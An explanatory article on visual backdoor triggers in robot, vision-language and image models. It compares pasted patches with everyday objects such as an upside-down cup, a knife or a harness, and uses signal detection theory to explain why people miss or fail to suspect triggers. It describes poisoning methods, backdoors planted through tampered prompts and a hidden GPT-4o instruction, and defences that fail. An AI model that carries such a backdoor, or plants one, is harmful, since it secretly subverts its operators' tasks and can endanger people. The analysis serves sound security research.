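# Why people miss visual backdoor triggers that fit the scene, and how these differ from visible patches

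## Backdoors, triggers and what it means to notice one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. The first attack of this kind, BadNets, showed in 2017 that a small patch in a picture could make an image classifier output a label the attacker chose, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recounts in its survey of attacks on machine learning. Later researchers applied the idea to robots, and some replaced the patch with objects that belong in the room.

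The owner of a kitchen robot arm might type "put the bowl on the plate", and the arm would do it. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists this task among the ten in LIBERO-Goal, one of four suites in LIBERO, a widely used simulated test bed for robotics. But if someone had tampered with the arm's training, it might miss the bowl whenever a cup stood upside down on the counter. An, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor of this sort in *FlowHijack*. Their simulated arm failed when the cup was upside down and mostly did its job when the cup stood upright or lay on its side.

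### What the robot takes in and puts out

The arm in the example runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Google introduced the term with its RT-2 model in July 2023, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that need both images and language as input and generate the control commands themselves.

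Those commands are numbers. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the output for a typical arm as seven numbers at each step: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation, and one for the gripper, where 0 means open and 1 means closed. They include no reason for the movement, so a person who watches the arm miss the bowl can see that it missed but isn't told why.

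Not every robot that uses a language model is a VLA. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a general vision-language model directed a humanoid to tidy a kitchen by calling ready-made skills from a library. Kawaharazuka and colleagues' definition of a VLA excludes such systems, but attackers can still plant backdoors in them. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in household agents that choose each action from a fixed list.

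### The two cases

Whatever the model, the definition of a backdoor has two cases:

- If the trigger is absent from the input, the model gives its normal output.
- If the trigger is present, the model gives the attacker's output.

Zhan and colleagues also account for time. The agent follows its benign policy before t̂, the first step at which the trigger comes into its view, and the attacker's policy from t̂ onward. In their example, an agent told to clean the room sees a knife, picks it up and places it on the sofa. By this formula, the agent keeps following the attacker's policy after the knife leaves its view, so an operator who looks only once the robot misbehaves may find no trigger in view.

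People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has modified so that a trained model gets them wrong, even though no one has tampered with the model. The attacker has to work out the modification. In one test, Li and colleagues printed a pattern of this kind and put it in front of a real robot arm. With a backdoor, the attacker does the work beforehand by tampering with training, and so is freer to choose which object will act as the trigger. Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) point out in *STEPTRIGGER* that otherwise harmless inputs can set off a backdoor. An upside-down cup, for example, causes no special reaction in an untampered arm.

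### Two success rates

The clean success rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the model completes its task. The attacker wants this rate to be high so that people keep using the model. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the tampered model as an ordinary download, and that users see it do well on standard tasks and install it.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials with the outcome the attacker wanted, but that outcome differs between papers. An and colleagues count any failure of the task. Li and colleagues use three separate rates for attacks meant to make the robot fail, freeze or carry out a chosen sequence of movements. *SilentDrift* (2026) measures how far task success falls relative to the clean success rate.

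The differences are large. In an invented example, the kitchen arm completes the bowl task in 80 of 100 trials without the cup. In 100 trials with the cup upside down, it completes the task in 20, never moves in 30, carries the bowl to the bin as the attacker intended in 40, and fumbles in 10.

| What counts as success for the attacker | Who uses it | ASR of this arm |
|---|---|---|
| The task fails | An and colleagues; Li and colleagues (untargeted) | 80% |
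| The arm stays still throughout | Li and colleagues (static) | 30% |
| The arm carries out the attacker's sequence | Li and colleagues (targeted) | 40% |
| Fall in success relative to the clean rate, (80 − 20) / 80 | *SilentDrift* | 75% |

Li and colleagues warn that counting every failure does not separate failures caused by the attack from those caused by the model's ordinary limits. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. Its experiments include models trained only on clean data and tested with the trigger in view. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, failed 32.3% of these trials on average, with a range from 21% to 56% across four suites. Under the definition in the first row of the table, a model with no backdoor would therefore have an ASR of about a third. A variant called OpenVLA-OFT failed only 5.8%, so the correction for ordinary failures depends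 heavily on the model.

### Who could notice, and when

The people who review the training data have the first chance to notice a backdoor. They see each image together with the movement the model should learn from it. A white square pasted into an image is easy to find, but an image of a kitchen with an upside-down cup may not have been edited at all. In that case only the movement paired with the image is wrong, and a reviewer who looks only at the images will miss it. Users often can't review the training data themselves. An and colleagues, like Zhan and colleagues, assume that an attacker retrains a public model and releases the result, so users receive the model without the images.

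Next, a tester runs the finished model on a set of tasks. The tester encounters the backdoor only if the trigger happens to appear in the tests, or if the attacker did such a poor job that the backdoor activates without it. When Zhan and colleagues used a simpler form of training, their agents switched to the attacker's behaviour on up to 80% of inputs that contained no trigger, which even a careless tester would catch. They designed the rest of their method to prevent this. NIST notes in its glossary that the trigger also has to be rare in normal operation, since otherwise the model would go wrong often enough to make its users suspicious.

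The last observer is the operator, who watches the robot or its camera feed while it works. Only the operator is likely to see the trigger and the failure as they happen, but the operator also has a job to do, and the feed shows only what a camera can pick up. Zhang and colleagues built a backdoor for a simulated four-legged robot that responds to the pressure pattern under its feet as it crosses a patch of small stones. A camera may show the stones but can't show the pressure readings.

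### Three ways of being hidden

A trigger can be too faint to see. NIST describes attacks that blend the trigger into the training data or hide it there with steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. Reviewers can't find such triggers by looking more carefully, so software has to search for them.

Other triggers are missed in plain view because the observer is attending to something else. An operator who is watching the gripper move to the bowl may never notice a cup at the edge of the counter. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Telling the operator where to look could be enough for them to notice the cup.

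The remaining possibility is that the observer sees the trigger clearly but has no reason to suspect it. NIST mentions face-recognition backdoors that respond to sunglasses and earrings. Sunglasses are easy to see, so telling people to look harder doesn't help them recognize the trigger.

Claims about "stealthy" triggers tend to confuse failing to notice an object with failing to suspect it. An and colleagues use ordinary objects and object states that suit the robot's setting as context-aware triggers. They call these triggers "exceptionally difficult to detect manually", partly because they are unlikely to change the "perceived objective", meaning what a person watching takes the current task to be. That may well be true of an upside-down cup, but an operator can look straight at the cup, describe it correctly, and still believe that the task is to put the bowl on the plate. The unchanged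 perceived objective makes suspicion less likely, but it doesn't show that anyone overlooked the cup.

### Noticing, suspecting and linking

It helps to separate three things an observer might do: notice the trigger (see that it is there), suspect it (judge it out of place or deliberate), and link it to the model's failure.

Suppose an operator is watching the kitchen arm. She sees the trigger, the upside-down cup by the sink, and could tell you its colour, so she has noticed it. She assumes somebody left it there to drain, so she does not suspect it. When the arm closes its gripper just short of the bowl, she blames a bad grasp, moves the bowl a little and tries again. She does not consider the cup as a cause, so she has not linked it to the failure.

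The three need not come in order. A visitor might find a strange sticker on the counter and think it suspicious, but never connect it with the arm. A patient tester might find from the logs that failures cluster in runs with an upside-down cup, without having thought the cup odd.

Linking a failure to its trigger is hard even when the trigger is in plain view. Suppose that a backdoored arm always fails when the cup is upside down. If an arm without the backdoor fails 32.3% of the time anyway, as OpenVLA did in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, then one failure with the cup upside down is only about three times as likely with a backdoor as without one (1 / 0.323). If the arm normally fails 5.8% of the time, the same failure is about 17 times as likely with a backdoor. The less reliable the robot, the harder it is to tell the backdoor's effects from ordinary failures. In both cases, an operator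 can accumulate evidence only by recording how the cup was placed on each run, and an operator who sees nothing strange about the cup has no reason to do that.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, measures how well an observer tells two kinds of situation apart. The observer views a series of scenes, some with the target and some without, and says whether each contains it. The hit rate H is the share of target scenes that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the other scenes that get a yes. Both rates are necessary because someone who always answers yes has a perfect hit rate, whether or not they can tell the scenes apart.

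Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of scene apart. The measure also separates ability from caution. A less cautious observer answers yes more often in both kinds of scene, which raises both H and F and can leave d′ unchanged.

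We can calculate d′ the same way for the backdoored model, since it also detects the trigger. Zhang and colleagues report that their robot's planner responded to 76.25% of real triggers and ignored 92.5% of false ones, such as bumps against a wall. If the remaining 7.5% count as false alarms, d′ is about 2.2.

We can ask a person two questions about the kitchen. The first is "Is there an upside-down cup?" Someone who says yes to 98% of the scenes with such a cup and to 2% of the scenes without one has a d′ of about 4.1, which is close to perfect.

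The second question is "Is this cup a trigger?" Suppose half the scenes come from a kitchen with a tampered arm and half from a kitchen with one that has not been tampered with, and the same upside-down cups appear in both. The observer can judge only by appearance, so she cannot tell the triggers from the harmless cups. If she labels 30% of the cups as triggers, she will on average label 30% of the real triggers and 30% of the harmless cups that way, and d′ is zero. If a warning makes her label 90% as triggers, both rates rise to 90% and d′ is still zero. Better eyesight, more time and a larger screen would not help, because whether a cup is a trigger depends on the arm's model.

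The zero depends on the harmless scenes containing the same cups. If upside-down cups are rare in a particular kitchen, an observer who flags every one will do better than chance, though perhaps not by enough to be useful. Suppose that one scene in a thousand contains a planted cup and that 5% of the harmless scenes contain an upside-down cup too. She would raise about 50 false alarms for every real trigger, and would probably soon stop flagging the cups.

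## Printed pictures and visible patches as triggers

The first backdoor attack used marks that anyone could see. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) began with greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, where a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough to trigger the backdoor. It then moved on to photographs of road signs, using the Faster R-CNN model to find each sign and classify it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign.

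The road-sign triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them into existing photographs with software. The backdoored models mislabelled stop signs as speed-limit signs in 90.3% of cases with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. On clean photographs their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered model, so a user who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three. A breakdown by type of sign would have shown that the bomb model recognized only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the untampered model.

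The physical evidence is a single photograph. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. So a real note can work, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and the test did not include a moving car.

### Why a fixed mark is easy to learn

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, write the pasting of a trigger into an image as

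x_poisoned = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ x_trigger

Here x is the original image, x_trigger is the mark, and ⊗ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where α is 0, the original image stays, and where α is 1, the mark replaces it. A solid patch has α = 1 throughout, so its pixels are the same in every poisoned image, while the rest of the image varies. Training makes a network rely on features that predict the label, and the patch predicts the attacker's label better than anything else in the image.

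High contrast makes a trigger even easier for the network to detect. Image networks of this type use filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture, multiply the pixels beneath them and add up the results. Suppose a corner is black (0) in every clean image and the trigger sets one pixel there to 1. A filter with weight w on that pixel gives 0 for a clean corner and w for a triggered one, so a single threshold separates the two without error. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner was always dark in their clean digits. When they inspected the tampered networks, they found filters in the first layer that seemed only to detect the mark.

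The road-sign models had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues suspect that the network had to build its detector over several layers because the signs, and therefore the triggers on them, appeared at many sizes and angles.

### When the mark moves or fades

A backdoor trained on one mark in one place can fail when the mark changes slightly. Li, Zhai and colleagues put a three-by-three-pixel square of black and grey in the bottom right corner of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label, was 100% when the square was in the same place as in training. It fell below 50% when they moved the square two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the ASR sharply, while brightening them made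 little difference. A filter with a threshold would produce this asymmetry, though they varied only the square's position and brightness, not its shape.

This brittleness suggests a simple defence, which is to flip each image left to right before the model classifies it. Flipping cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to about 1%, but it did nothing against a symmetrical trigger, and an attacker who prepared for such changes during training got the rate back to 100%. Li, Zhai and colleagues also printed some of the triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary attack failed on these photographs and the adapted attack worked, but they don't say how many prints they tried.

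The Post-it note on the stop sign probably worked because the road-sign models had been trained on the mark at many sizes. If a trigger tolerated less variation, an operator who nudged the camera might stop it from working without ever learning that the backdoor was there.

### A dog in a helmet by the road

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids this problem because no network has to learn the mark. A language model reads a few examples of instructions paired with programs, then writes short programs that control a robot or a car. The attacker tampers with some of the examples so that when the user's instruction contains a word such as "slowly", the model writes a program that includes an innocent-looking command. The attacker also supplies the code that this command runs, which uses the vehicle's own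 camera software to check for a dog and makes the vehicle misbehave if it finds one.

This stretches the usual definition of a backdoor, since the hidden rule is in examples and code rather than learned in training. It also makes the trigger a category, so any picture that the software recognizes as belonging to it will work. In a separate test on image questions, Liu and colleagues made "kite" the trigger and tried five different pictures of kites. The attack succeeded 86.9% of the time on average.

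Here, "contextual" refers mainly to the tampered examples, which form part of the language model's context, the text it reads before it answers. It does not mean that the picture fits the scene, since a dog in a helmet is out of place on a road. Liu and colleagues also describe visual triggers that depend on context, such as a tomato in a house, and they used a blue phone on a coffee table in a simulated home, but the road trials used no trigger of this kind.

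For those trials they used an A4-sized picture of the dog. They instructed the test vehicle, built on a commercial self-driving chassis, to go straight slowly and stop behind a box. They also ran three tasks with Jetbots, small wheeled robots, on an indoor track with a smaller picture beside the lane.

| Task | Runs per condition | Failures without the picture | Attack success with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
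| Jetbot, keeping its lane | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| Jetbot, avoiding the robot ahead | 20 | 25% | 90% |
| Jetbot, parking | 20 | 25% | 95% |
| Test vehicle, stopping at cardboard boxes | 10 | 0% | 80% |

With only ten runs, the estimate is imprecise, and eight collisions give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true collision rate. Still, if the picture made no difference, a gap as large as eight collisions against none would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

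As with an unreliable robot arm, the Jetbots' ordinary failures would help to hide the picture's effect, since failure in the lane task was only five times as likely with the dog in view. The test vehicle never hit the boxes without the picture, so it would be easier to connect the collisions to the picture, though perhaps not in time. In three of the eight collisions the vehicle began to warn and brake, but only in the last half-second. Liu and colleagues put a human driver's average reaction time at 2.5 seconds, so a safety driver would have had to distrust the picture before the vehicle did anything wrong.

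In the two runs without a collision, the camera software missed the dog because of distance and angle. It is unknown whether people would have spotted the dog. Liu and colleagues asked programmers to look for tampering in the code, but report no test in which anyone looked for the picture.

Because the backdoor also needs a trigger word, the picture is harder to link to the vehicle's misbehavior. Suppose a suspicious driver puts the picture back by the road and repeats the trip, but leaves out the word "slowly". The vehicle will probably drive normally, and the driver will conclude that the picture is harmless. The attack that Li and colleagues built for *AttackVLA* also requires both an object in view and a phrase in the instruction. They ran it on real robots as well as in simulation.

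### A block, a mug and a stick

*BadVLA* (2025) brought visible triggers to VLAs, using a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The paper describes the mug and similar objects as physical triggers, but it reports only simulated trials.

Its ASR has yet another definition:

ASR = min(1, (1 − B₁ / U₁) × (B₀ / U₀)) × 100%

B is the success rate of the backdoored model, and U is the success rate of an untampered one. The subscript is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Dividing by U₁ corrects for failures that would have happened anyway, including any that the mug causes by being in the way. The second factor lowers the score if the attack damages normal performance. On LIBERO's long tasks with the pixel block, the backdoored model failed every triggered trial, but the ASR was 98.2% rather than 100% because the success rate without the trigger had fallen from 96.7% to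 95.0%. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the ASR was 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick.

The trigger's position hardly mattered in these experiments, unlike in those of Li, Zhai and colleagues. A patch covering 1% of the image also worked, though somewhat less well than one covering 10%. *BadVLA* treats this as a trade-off between strength and visibility, but reports measurements only of strength. Its formal definition of a trigger limits the total change in pixel values, supposedly to ensure stealth, but that limit is a poor guide to whether a person would notice a red mug.

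The tampering changed the model's response to the trigger. The paper compares the model's internal representations of the same scene with and without the trigger, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.98 before the tampering and 0.21 after it. The trigger barely affects an untampered model's representations, and a person watching the arm might also consider it irrelevant. The failure doesn't reveal the mug as the cause either, because the arm starts along a normal path and gradually drifts off it, as it might after an ordinary error.

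### Ink that appears under a lamp

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, used lighting to hide a trigger. They drew a heart on road signs in fluorescent ink, which is transparent in ordinary light and turns red under ultraviolet. Even a careful observer can't see the heart until someone switches on an ultraviolet lamp, so this kind of concealment doesn't depend on whether a heart belongs on a road sign.

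Once the lamp is on, a driver can see the heart as well as the camera can, so Yuan and colleagues also wanted it to pass for graffiti. They scored examples of real graffiti on six properties, such as how common the subject was and how much it interfered with reading the sign, and modelled the heart on the example with the lowest total. They also kept it away from the centre of the sign because they expected it to attract attention there, although it would have worked slightly better. They relied on their own judgement for these choices and report no test on drivers or passers-by. In their table of rival attacks, "stealthiness" means that the attacker escapes exposure, not that people would miss the mark.

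The researchers photographed real signs with the heart lit up and tested 104 of these images on two object detectors and two vision-language models, but not on a complete vehicle. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of triggered images that produced the intended error, was at least 94% for every model. Strong daylight washed out the glow and lowered the rate, to 88% for one detector, so the attack worked best when the heart was easiest to see. One model mentioned the heart in its wrong answer, describing a sign bearing the number 100 as a stop sign "with a heart drawn on it". A person reading that answer would have known about the heart but might well have taken it for a harmless detail.

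### What makes a patch stand out

Contrast is the difference in brightness or colour between a mark and its surroundings. It helps people find a yellow note on a red sign for much the same reason that it helps a network learn a bright pixel in a black corner. An attacker who tones the patch down to hide it from people therefore risks weakening its effect on the model. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that dimming the grey square weakened their attack, and shrinking the mark weakened the attacks in both *BadVLA* and *FIGhost*. None of these experiments measured how much less often people notice a dimmer or smaller patch.

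Sharp edges are another cue, especially when someone has pasted the patch in with software. Gu and colleagues could scale their marks to each sign but had no record of the sign's angle, so a mark on a sign turned to one side still faced the camera squarely. A reviewer of the training images could spot the mismatch. A real Post-it note looks more natural than its pasted copy because it tilts with the sign and shares its light and shadow.

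A patch also has no function in the scene. People can explain even a bright red mug on a kitchen counter, because someone drinks from it. A flower on a stop sign does nothing for drivers, so a viewer trying to explain it has to think about who put it there.

Software defences can exploit a patch's confinement to one small area. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence for VLAs, targets patches and objects that occupy a compact part of the image. It is not guaranteed to restore normal behaviour when the trigger cannot be separated from the objects in the task.

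### Seen but not suspected

An and colleagues call the visual triggers of earlier work conspicuous and easy to identify. They are conspicuous, but a person can recognize a yellow square as a Post-it note without realizing it is a trigger, and has little reason to suspect one on a street. Many road signs already carry bright graffiti, as Yuan and colleagues observed, and even the dog in the helmet might be mistaken for a lost-pet notice. A driver who sees a note on a stop sign can still read the sign, and will probably take the note for a prank. If the car then fails to stop, she is more likely to blame the car than the note.

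A context-aware trigger has its clearest advantage over a patch where stickers are rare, such as on a kitchen counter. The owner of the kitchen arm knows what is on her counter and would probably ask who had stuck a picture of a bomb there, but she would be less likely to ask about an upside-down cup. On a street full of stickers, the context-aware trigger may have little advantage.

Reviewers of training data have a better chance than drivers of noticing a trigger, because they can compare images. Graffiti varies from sign to sign, so the same flower at the bottom of dozens of stop signs looks deliberate. In *BadNets*, each of those stop signs was also labeled as a speed-limit sign, which is an obvious mistake even to a reviewer who overlooks the flower. A wrong movement in a robot's training data would be much harder to spot.

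## Everyday objects as triggers

Sunglasses on a face are a more common sight than a flower on a stop sign. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested whether things people wear could replace the patch in attacks on face recognition, in which a model names the person in a photograph. The attacker wants the model to identify anyone wearing the trigger as a chosen target person.

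Wenger and colleagues used seven triggers: a bandana, sunglasses, clip-on earrings, white tape, coloured dot stickers, and two temporary face tattoos. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, and collected 3,205 pictures, 2,670 of which showed a trigger. The volunteers wore the objects, so the triggers cast shadows and turned with the head, unlike the pasted marks in *BadNets*.

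They then put backdoors into three standard image networks. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of photographs containing the trigger that the network labels as the target, averaged over ten choices of target. Networks without a backdoor have an ASR of 10%, as expected when one person in ten is the target.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% |
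| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Six of the objects worked well, though the tape was weaker on DenseNet. The earrings did worst on the other two networks. Their 85% success rate on DenseNet is misleading, because part of it probably comes from the network predicting the target too often, whether or not it detects earrings. The earring models tended to predict the target by mistake, and DenseNet's accuracy on photographs without a trigger had dropped to 63%.

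### Why the earrings failed

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings but worked well, so size probably doesn't explain why the earrings worked poorly. Wenger and colleagues attributed the difference to location. A heat map showed that the middle of the face influenced the network's output most, and earrings hang at the edge.

To test whether an object's position affects the attack, researchers moved the objects with image-editing software and retrained the network each time. Moving an earring to the middle of the face raised the attack success rate on VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses to the neck lowered it from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana there lowered it from 98% to 72%.

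DenseNet's results fit this explanation less well. Sunglasses at the neck had an ASR of 100%, slightly higher than on the face, but the network's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 98% to 82%. Wenger and colleagues think that a network that makes little use of the trigger instead learns some other feature of the poisoned photographs, perhaps the shape of a nose, and then misidentifies people who share that feature.

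Earrings are among the most ordinary of the seven objects. A guard checking faces at a gate would not question them, but would ask about coloured dots on someone's cheek. The dots still worked as a trigger on all three networks. Whether an object looks natural to people is separate from whether a network can learn it as a trigger. Wenger and colleagues describe physical objects as stealthier than digital marks, but they tested only whether networks learned the triggers, not whether people noticed or suspected them. The dots and the tape are closer to patches, since neither has any purpose on a face.

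Wenger and colleagues tried four automatic defences that researchers had tested only on digital marks, and all four did badly. One of them, Activation Clustering, looks for training images that cause unusual activity inside the network. It missed between 35% and 76% of the poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged between 58% and 74% of the clean ones. Wenger and colleagues suspect that the network can already represent real objects such as sunglasses, so these objects cause little unusual activity.

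### Triggers already in the photographs

In 2020, researchers had to take those photographs themselves, which limited who could study such attacks and which objects they could try. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, found that existing image collections already contain suitable pictures. Many photographs of tables, for example, include a pencil. If someone relabels those pictures as chairs and leaves the labels on the other table pictures unchanged, a model trained on the collection learns to classify a table with a pencil on it as a chair.

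Researchers searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for possible triggers by counting how often each pair of objects appears in the same picture. The counts form a network in which each kind of object is a point, and a thicker line between two points means the objects share more pictures. An object with thick lines to many others could serve as a trigger for many classes. In Open Images, for example, jeans appear with skateboards, guitars, motorcycles and high heels. Models trained on relabelled pictures found this way behaved like those trained on hand-made collections.

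The counts also roughly indicate what viewers expect. Jeans appear in pictures of motorcycles because riders wear them, so few people would find them strange there. But jeans are probably too common to make a good trigger.

### Objects chosen to suit the picture

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, used an image generator to add the object to the picture. The title lists the four properties they want, which they shorten to VSSC:

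- Visible: the trigger is large enough to survive blurring and compression.
- Semantic: it is a recognizable thing, so the attacker can later use a real one.
- Sample-specific: it looks different in every picture, as a real object would.
- Compatible: it suits the rest of the image.

The triggers were a red flower or a harness in pictures of dogs, and nuts or strawberries in pictures of food. The generator determined where the object went and matched its size and lighting to the picture.

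Each flower looks different, so the network has to learn what flowers have in common, which makes the backdoor less brittle. Wang, Chen and colleagues printed triggered pictures of dogs and photographed the prints. A fixed black-and-white patch, which had an ASR of 99.6% on the original files, failed on every print, while the flower had an ASR of 97.6% on the prints. (All the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/42, so it probably used 42 prints.) They also took 100 photographs of real scenes with each object. The ASR on these ranged from 59% to 100%, depending on the object, the network and the share of training data altered. A backdoor learned from generated flowers therefore responds to real ones, though less reliably.

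They also tested five defences designed to repair the model or keep it from learning the backdoor. Most were newer than those in the 2020 study. Three cut the flower's ASR from about 96% to between 16% and 18%, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by seven to nine points. The other two left the ASR at 65% and 88%. For the harness, one defence cut the ASR to about 1%, while another that had worked against the flower left it at 60%. Object triggers no longer defeat every defence, but the results depend heavily on the object.

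After each edit, a vision-language model, rather than a person, judged whether the object looked natural by answering yes-or-no questions, including whether the object was "compatible with the background". If any answer was no, the software tried again, and it eventually dropped the picture if the edits kept failing. Vision-language models learn from pictures and text that people have produced, so their answers may partly match human expectations, but they are still a poor substitute for asking people. Wang, Chen and colleagues did ask people, but they asked a different question.

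### What forty people judged

After learning how six attacks worked, forty volunteers judged 20 pictures per attack, 10 of them tampered with. For the VSSC attack, all 20 pictures showed a dog in a harness. Ten of the harnesses were real and ten came from an image generator. The volunteers accepted 58.5% of the generated harnesses as real and rejected 44% of the real ones as fake. Their average error of 51.3% is about what guessing would give.

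The volunteers' hit rate was 41.5% and their false-alarm rate was 44%, which gives a d′ (signal detection theory's measure of sensitivity) of about −0.06, effectively zero. They could not tell a generated harness from a photographed one, so looking harder would probably not help a reviewer who searches training images for signs of editing.

But the volunteers may well have noticed the harness each time. Every picture had one, so the test could not show that they missed it. It also could not show whether they would have suspected a harness if nobody had mentioned tampering.

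The comparison with the other five attacks is misleading for a related reason. In those tests the untampered pictures contained no trigger, so the volunteers could look for the trigger itself. They were wrong only 1.9% of the time about an attack that blends a second picture into the first (d′ of about 4.2), and 35.4% of the time about one that slightly warps the image (d′ of about 0.8). If Wang, Chen and colleagues had mixed their harnessed dogs with dogs that had no harness, the volunteers would have known what to look for and would probably have spotted nearly all the harnesses. The researchers deliberately avoided that comparison because they wanted to test whether the object suits the picture.

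A trigger that suits every picture is also harder to find when the pictures are more varied. Wang, Chen and colleagues added red flowers to a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, and conceded that some of the flowers looked unrealistic beside vehicles. The attack still had a high success rate.

### A compact disc beside a robot arm

*TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested object triggers on a real robot arm. Instead of a VLA, the arm uses a language model to break the instruction into steps, a vision model to find the objects, and ready-made routines to move. The attacker inserts a vision-language model between the language model and the vision model. This extra model passes on the names of the objects unchanged unless it detects the trigger. With a yellow compact disc in view, it swaps the names, so the instruction to put rubbish in the bin becomes an instruction to put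 the bin in the rubbish.

In the first version, Wang, Pan and colleagues trained the extra model to respond to the disc. In three later versions, they instead used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, with a hidden written instruction describing what to look for. No network had to learn the trigger in these versions, as in Liu and colleagues' attack with the picture of a dog. Wang, Pan and colleagues tested all four versions on 18 household-style instructions with four vision models. The table gives the averages.

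| Effect of the trigger | Trigger | Clean success rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 59% | |
| Reorders the objects (trained model) | Yellow disc | 53% | 17% |
| Reorders the objects (GPT-4o) | Blue block | 50% | 35% |
| Leaves the objects where they are (GPT-4o) | Textured pen | 59% | 56% |
| Substitutes an object of the attacker's choice (GPT-4o) | Yellow disc | 59% | 44% |

ASR here is the share of triggered trials in which the arm does what the attacker specified. Results varied widely around the averages. The last attack succeeded in 83% of trials with one vision model and in none with another. The arm also completed only 31% of ordinary tasks with that second model, and an arm that often fails to find the bin will often fail to follow the attacker's instruction too. In simulators, with different control software, the three GPT-4o attacks averaged between 86% and 90%,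 so simulated rates may not predict rates on a real bench.

Wang, Pan and colleagues say their triggers are common items that can lie in view "without raising suspicion", but their experiments measured the robot arm's behaviour and did not test whether bystanders would be suspicious. A disc is common in that nearly everyone can name it, but it is less clear whether people would expect a bright yellow one next to a robot arm.

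### A knife in a simulated home

In *BEAT*, Zhan and colleagues used objects that people expect in a home as triggers in two household simulators. In one, the trigger is a kitchen knife, which the agent carries to the sofa. In the other, it is a vase, which the agent picks up and drops on the floor. They tested each agent in 100 scenarios with the trigger and 100 without. A triggered trial counts towards the attack success rate only if the knife ends up on the sofa or the vase ends up on the floor.

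The highest attack success rate (ASR) was 80.8%, for an agent built on the open model InternVL3 with the vase as the trigger. With the knife, the same model reached 74.1%. Qwen2-VL, another open model, reached 77.9% with the knife and 59.2% with the vase. None of these agents activated the backdoor in a home without the trigger, but each was tested on at most 100 such scenarios per trigger, so a true false-activation rate of up to about 3% remains possible.

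The agents completed only 18% to 34% of their ordinary tasks, about the same as agents trained without a backdoor. They carried out the attacker's task much more reliably than their owners' instructions, probably because it was always the same.

An object such as a knife is harder to learn as a trigger than a fixed patch, whose pixels stay the same. As the agent moves, the knife's pixels and outline change with the angle, the distance, the light and whatever stands in front of it.

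Suppose a simple detector counts shiny pixels. A knife seen from the side might cover 400 of them, a distant knife seen edge-on 20, and a spoon 150. A threshold of 200 pixels excludes the spoon but misses the distant knife, while a threshold of 15 catches both knives but also the spoon. No threshold separates the knives from the spoon, so the network has to learn what distinguishes knives from other cutlery.

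Agents that Zhan and colleagues trained in the simpler way made both kinds of error. The full method adds pairs of images from the same moment in the same room, one with the trigger and one without, together with the action the attacker wants in each case. The two images are otherwise identical, so only the trigger can account for the different action. With the knife as the trigger, this addition raised Qwen2-VL's attack success rate from 47.6% to 77.9% and reduced its false activations from 7% to zero.

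When the vase attack failed, it was usually because the backdoor did not activate, sometimes when the vase was small or partly hidden. The knife was easier to detect because the simulator used for that attack draws a box around each object in the image, which a real camera doesn't do. All the experiments were simulated.

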